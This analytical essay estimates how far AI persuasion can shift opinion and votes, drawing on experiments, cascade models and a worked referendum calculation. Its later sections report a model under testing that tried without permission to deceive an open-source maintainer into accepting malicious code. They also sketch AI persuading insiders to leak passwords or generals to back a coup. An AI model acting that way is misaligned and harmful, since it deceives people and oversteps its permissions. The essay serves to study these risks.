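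Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 British and American adults into a group chat with three agents. All three agents disagreed with some participants throughout. With others, only one disagreed, or one disagreed at first and the other two later joined it. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and by the largest amount when all three agents opposed them throughout. On questions of value, such as which policy people preferred, the pattern of agreement made very little difference.

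The size of the factual effect is hard to interpret because the clearest comparison counted changes of opinion in either direction, including away from the agents' position. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected that they were working together, and became firmer in their original view. The operators of a real swarm would try to hide its coordination, so it might provoke less resistance. But political arguments are often about values, and agreement among the agents had little effect on those questions.

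One dissenting voice can also weaken a consensus. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time. People relied too heavily on the AIs when nearly all of them agreed, but a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. If this also holds on social media, a faked consensus would work best where nobody can reply, and one real user who objects on an open forum might weaken it considerably.

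Earlier experiments on whether people conform to robots had mixed results. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people went along with a group of robots in one experiment but not in another, and in a third, children conformed while adults tended to resist. People also changed their preferences more after watching a robot persuade another agent than when it tried to persuade them directly. That is a reason to worry about fake accounts staging arguments in which one pretends to be persuaded.

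The largest field experiment, reported in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026), used comments from real people rather than AI. About a million American Facebook users saw posts from a racial justice organisation. Some posts had no comments, while others had two, which were both supportive, both opposing or one of each. Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 43%, while supportive ones had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%.

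A couple of comments, which an AI could easily write, can influence people who read them. But the percentages start from a very low base. Adding comments of any kind raised total engagement with the posts by 0.065 percentage points, or about 650 people in every million. The results also suggest that fake accounts would have more success attacking a cause than making one look popular.

Cruder attempts to influence people online can fail. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards from accounts that looked either human or automated. The awards did not make people more active, and people became slightly less active when a bot said it had given the award by lottery. But the experiment tested awards, not arguments, and the researchers warn that AI accounts able to hold a conversation might do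 better.

### Starting a cascade and steering it

Even if a swarm could set off a cascade, its operator would not necessarily control what happened next. Suppose a persuader wants exactly 40 of Granovetter's 100 people to protest, enough to embarrass the police without starting a riot. Besides persuading somebody to start, the persuader must find the person whose threshold is 40, raise it to 41, and make sure that nobody else joins on a whim, or all 100 will join.

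The direction of a cascade is even harder to control than its size. When the townspeople find out that most of them dislike the mayor, they act on what they already wanted, which may not be what the persuader wants. They might replace the mayor with somebody the persuader likes even less. Rival persuaders can also join in once the old order has broken down.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of AI agents disrupting a group without controlling it. Players met in random pairs for 40 rounds and tried to agree on how to describe an abstract shape. When AI agents made up an eighth of the group, agreement was 8% stronger than among people alone, and it followed the humans' descriptions. When agents made up a third, agreement was 23% weaker. The group settled firmly on the agents' way of seeing the shape, as triangles and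 squares rather than, say, a sitting rabbit, only when agents made up three-quarters of the group.

These agents were not a swarm, because they had no instructions to push a particular description. In a further test with groups that were one-third agents, the researchers told the agents to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. Agreement became weaker still, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the agreement that remained. A minority of stubborn AI accounts may be better at preventing agreement than at leading people to a chosen conclusion. Centola's committed minorities did better with a similar share of the group, but the other participants in his experiment lost money whenever they failed to match.

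An actor who only wants disorder doesn't need to control what people do. If the actor tries to start trouble in 500 towns, with a 1% chance of success in each, they can expect about five successes without being able to predict where. Those could do serious harm, but they wouldn't keep a population doing what the actor wanted for months or years.

Preventing a cascade comes much closer to control. The mayor only has to keep the first five critics from being heard, or make each of the 80 believe that hardly anyone agrees with them, and doesn't have to steer the town in any particular direction. AI accounts could help by praising the mayor whenever somebody complains, and a state that also controlled the news could hide most of the complaints. Nobody has tested how well AI would do this in a real community. The suppression would also have to be continuous, because the 80 would still want the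 mayor gone, and five people complaining in the market square could be enough to bring out the rest.

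## Working through an estimate, now and for stronger AI

Nobody can reliably calculate whether a protest will spread, because that depends on thresholds nobody has measured. But when people decide separately, as they do in a secret ballot, you can estimate the effect of persuasion by multiplying four numbers:

Net shift = reach × effect on those reached × share that lasts × share left after rival campaigns

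The effect is in percentage points and the other three are fractions. The last fraction accounts for people a rival campaign wins over. If a campaign gains 1,000 supporters but its rival wins over 500 people, half the gain is left.

Suppose a state with 3 million voters is about to hold a referendum. A campaign could text the voters, a company could give its popular chatbot a hidden instruction, or, in the extreme case, every voter could have a long conversation with a chatbot and hear no reply from the other side.

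### A texting campaign

The campaign texts all 3 million voters a month before the vote. In the figures Tadepalli quotes, 1.7% of people replied and 10% to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. At those rates, 0.17% to 0.34% of the voters, or 5,100 to 10,200 people, would stay that long.

The overt conversation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* moved people by 21 points. If these conversations work as well, the shift across the state is 0.04 to 0.07 points. Based on the American election study by Lin and colleagues, about a third of that should remain on polling day. If the rival campaign is half as effective, it cancels half of what remains. The net shift is then 0.006 to 0.012 points, or about 180 to 360 votes.

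The 21-point figure is generous because it comes from a policy on which few people have firm views. With the 2-point shift that chatbots achieved in the Harris-Trump contest, the campaign would gain only 17 to 34 votes.

However, the estimate includes no votes gained from people who replied and left within the hour. If all 51,000 repliers were as easy to persuade as those who stayed longer, the gain would be about 1,800 votes. The reply rate is also uncertain, since other figures from the 2026 campaigns range from under 1% to 10%.

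### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Suppose half the voters use the company's chatbot. In the stealth experiment, eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by about 1 point on average. The same effect on half the voters would move the whole electorate by about 0.5 points. If a rival campaign again cancels half of that, 0.25 points remain, or 7,500 votes.

This case needs no separate allowance for fading as long as the instruction stays in place until polling day. The researchers measured opinion at the end of the eight weeks, when people had already had time to forget the earlier arguments.

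The 1-point figure is imprecise. On the experiment's more precise three-question scale, the stealth effect was about a tenth of the overt one. If the same ratio applied to votes, the stealth effect would be about 2 points, which would double the estimate to 15,000 votes.

### Everyone listens and nobody replies

If every voter has the overt conversation and there is no rival campaign, the shift is 21 points immediately afterwards and about 7 points a month later.

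Even this estimate overstates the gain. The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already thought, so the 21 points is its effect on people who don't yet agree. If 40% of voters already support the proposal, only the other 60% can be persuaded. Support then rises by 12.6 points to about 53%, and falls back to about 44% after a month. The smaller estimates for texting and stealth persuasion are too high for the same reason, since they are calculated as if everyone reached were an opponent.

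On the other hand, the change in opinion may fade more slowly when nobody hears the other side. The one-third figure comes from a country in the middle of an election campaign. If all the change lasted, support would stay at 53%.

| Input | Texting campaign | Hidden instruction | Everyone listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.17% to 0.34% | 50% | 100% |
| Effect on those reached | 21 points | 1 point | 21 points |
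| Share that lasts | One third | Already included | One third |
| Share left after rivals | Half | Half | All |
| Net shift | 0.006 to 0.012 points | 0.25 points | 7 points |

### Which claims the estimates support

The hidden instruction could just reverse a referendum heading for 50.2% to 49.8%. The texting campaign could overturn a lead of a few hundred votes, but not one that large. The modest claim, that persuasive AI could tip a close vote, is therefore plausible.

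Neither of them comes close to raising support from 40% to 55% for months. Even if the chatbot talked to everyone and no one argued the other side, support would fall slightly short of 55%, and most of the gain would disappear unless the chatbot kept talking to people or the absence of rival messages slowed the fading.

The three estimates measure support for a proposal, not compliance with something people would otherwise refuse, so none of them shows that a society could be controlled. They also do not test whether an AI could gain power for itself, which might take only a few well-placed people.

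The most important input differs from case to case. The next table shows how many times larger the net shift would be if one input were perfect and the others stayed the same.

| Input made perfect | Texting campaign | Hidden instruction | Everyone listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | About 300 to 600 times | 2 times | No change |
| Effect on those reached | 5 times | 100 times | 5 times |
| Share that lasts | 3 times | No change | 3 times |
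| Share left after rivals | 2 times | 2 times | No change |

Reach matters far more than anything else for the texting campaign. The company with the popular chatbot already has an audience, so its main problem is that hidden arguments are weak. Once everyone is listening, the result depends on how persuasive the conversation is and how long its effect lasts.

### Mistakes in the arithmetic

The most common mistake is to apply a survey effect to the whole population. That would give 630,000 votes (21 per cent of 3 million), which is 300 to 600 times too high. The texting campaign would win over only about 1,100 to 2,100 people, even before the effect fades.

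Counting reach twice makes the opposite error. The 1-point effect is already an average over everyone in the stealth group, including the 40% who never saw a message about basic income, so multiplying it by 60% would adjust for them twice. Multiplying it by the 3.4% of conversations that mentioned basic income would give an answer about 30 times too low. A figure for reach belongs in the calculation only if the effect was measured on the people reached. The stealth estimate counts half the electorate as reach because the experiment did not include people who never use the chatbot.

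Treating a change of opinion as an action is also a mistake. If 210,000 people come to support a proposal, not all of them will vote for it, and far fewer will march for it. An estimate of action is better based on an experiment that measured action. In the British petition experiments, conversations raised signing by up to about 20 percentage points. With the texting campaign's reach, that effect would produce roughly 1,000 to 2,000 extra signatures from 3 million voters. No such figure exists for informing on a neighbour or giving up a right, so any estimate for those would be a guess.

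### Why stronger AI might break the estimate

All these inputs come from AI that existed in 2026 or earlier. In October 2026, Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, judged that AI was somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion. Linch's judgment used a broad sense of persuasion that includes building relationships, capturing attention and founding movements as well as winning arguments.

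Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could soon be considerably better at persuasion than the best humans. Linch's examples are an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or than Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, at diplomacy. Persuasion at that level would not require hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

Linch also thinks experiments may understate what current models can do. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments GPT-4o wrote in the style of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and the arguments scored at about the 78th percentile of human replies. When University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI on the forum itself, the AI reached about the 98th percentile.

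The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on quality ratings and the second on how often people said they had reconsidered. The Zurich team also chose the best of 16 drafts, and some of its accounts lied about who they were. But a determined persuader would probably do both. Ethics rules stop most researchers from allowing such lies, so Linch is right that polite experiments may be a poor guide to what a dishonest persuader could achieve.

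Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, had given the main reasons for doubt a month earlier. Simon thinks being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

The texting estimate supports the point about attention. Even an AI that converted everyone it talked to for an hour would shift the vote by only 0.17 to 0.34 points before any of the effect faded. But that is enough to decide some close referendums. The argument is also little reassurance about a company whose chatbot already has people's attention.

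Attention may also be less scarce for a better persuader, since people may talk longer to a more interesting AI and recommend it to friends. Suppose a stronger AI had long conversations with 3.4% of voters instead of 0.34%, changed 42% of their minds instead of 21%, and made two-thirds of the change last instead of a third. Together, this tenfold increase and two doublings would raise the shift from about 0.02 points to nearly 1 point, before accounting for any rival campaign.

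To move a whole state by 15 points, the AI would need, for example, to have long conversations with half of all voters and change the minds of 45% of them, if two-thirds of that change lasted and there was no rival campaign. If the other side had equally good AI, much of the gain could cancel out. The forecast is therefore more worrying if one actor has a long lead or controls what people hear.

Campaigns could test whether better AI attracts more attention by randomly assigning voters to an older or a newer model and comparing how many reply and how long they stay in the conversation. The newer model would also have to write the first text, since humans usually write it now.

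### Years of conversation with the same AI

People might also come to trust an AI they have used for years. The stealth experiment offers some support for this: participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks they used it before the hidden instruction began. Those who already used another AI could start by giving the chatbot a document describing their preferences.

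Even so, eight weeks of hidden arguments from this familiar chatbot had little effect. That counts against the idea that a few weeks of growing trust make people easy to influence, but it is little evidence of what would happen after ten years of confiding in the same AI.

Simon's point about attention is weak here, because a person who talks to an AI every evening already gives it plenty of attention. The point about entrenched views is stronger. Fox News viewers who were paid to watch CNN for a month learned a great deal but barely changed their opinion of Trump. If a trusted AI also fails to change deep loyalties, it may have the most influence on new issues and on young people who have not yet formed a view.

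After an outside assessment found that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, Linch also became somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI could do AI research entirely on its own. By then, a powerful AI might have other ways to gain influence, and forecasts based on today's elections would be of little use.

### Persuading a few powerful people

A hundred senior officials would be only 0.003% of the 3 million voters, so persuading all of them would barely change an estimate of public opinion, but they matter because of what they control. Many will probably also use AI at work, in which case they are already paying attention to it.

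In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much AI influences experts who work with it. Fifty professional analysts studied a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, according to the company's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

At four points in the analysis, and again for the recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know that the agent's preferences were assigned.

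On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time expected by chance, so the agent settled most of these decisions. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. But the agent's preferences on the earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis needs repeating, but it suggests that an AI could shape an expert's conclusion without arguing for it.

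The analysts were often unaware of this influence or did not mention it. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. If an official's adviser relied on AI in the same way, the official might be following the AI's preference without the official or the adviser realising it.

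These results show that Simon's attention bottleneck offers little protection inside an office. They are a much weaker test of entrenched views, because both options were reasonable and the analysts had little to lose, so some may have gone along with the agent to save effort. The agent's preference did make people 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. But changing your mind about a statistical method is very different from giving a stranger a password or joining a coup.

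An AI might not need to change an insider's values. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something truly in their interests and show them the evidence. AI could become superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and whoever controls the AI. Binder regards this honest persuasion as the minimum an advanced AI could achieve, before it tries any manipulation.

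The argument avoids the problem of entrenched views, but it works only where such a bargain exists. An engineer who risks prison for leaking a password may have no good reason to do it, however clever the AI is. Somebody who accepts a good offer has not been controlled, although two people can strike a bargain that harms everybody else, as when a minister trades public powers for private advantage.

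There is already some evidence of AI trying to influence people in useful positions. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge during testing, tried without permission to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. It also notes that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. These examples don't show how often an AI would succeed, but both involve people with access to something valuable and don't depend on a large audience.

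The danger depends partly on how many people have to agree. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of persuading any one employee to reveal a password, and it approaches 50 employees who all know it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 64%. Suppose instead that the AI needs all of five generals to support a coup and has a 20% chance with each. If their decisions are also independent, its chance of persuading all five is about 1 in 3,000.

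The generals' decisions would not really be independent. Linch points out that persuasion can change what people expect others to do, for example by convincing each general that all the others support the coup. If four of them would join once they believed the others had, the AI might need to overcome only one general's private objections.

Simon's bottlenecks protect poorly against this kind of deception, since the generals could keep their own views and still be misled about one another's. A safe way to check what the others think would protect them better. A general can discover the lie by speaking privately to the other four, but may not dare to ask if even raising the subject carries a fear of arrest.
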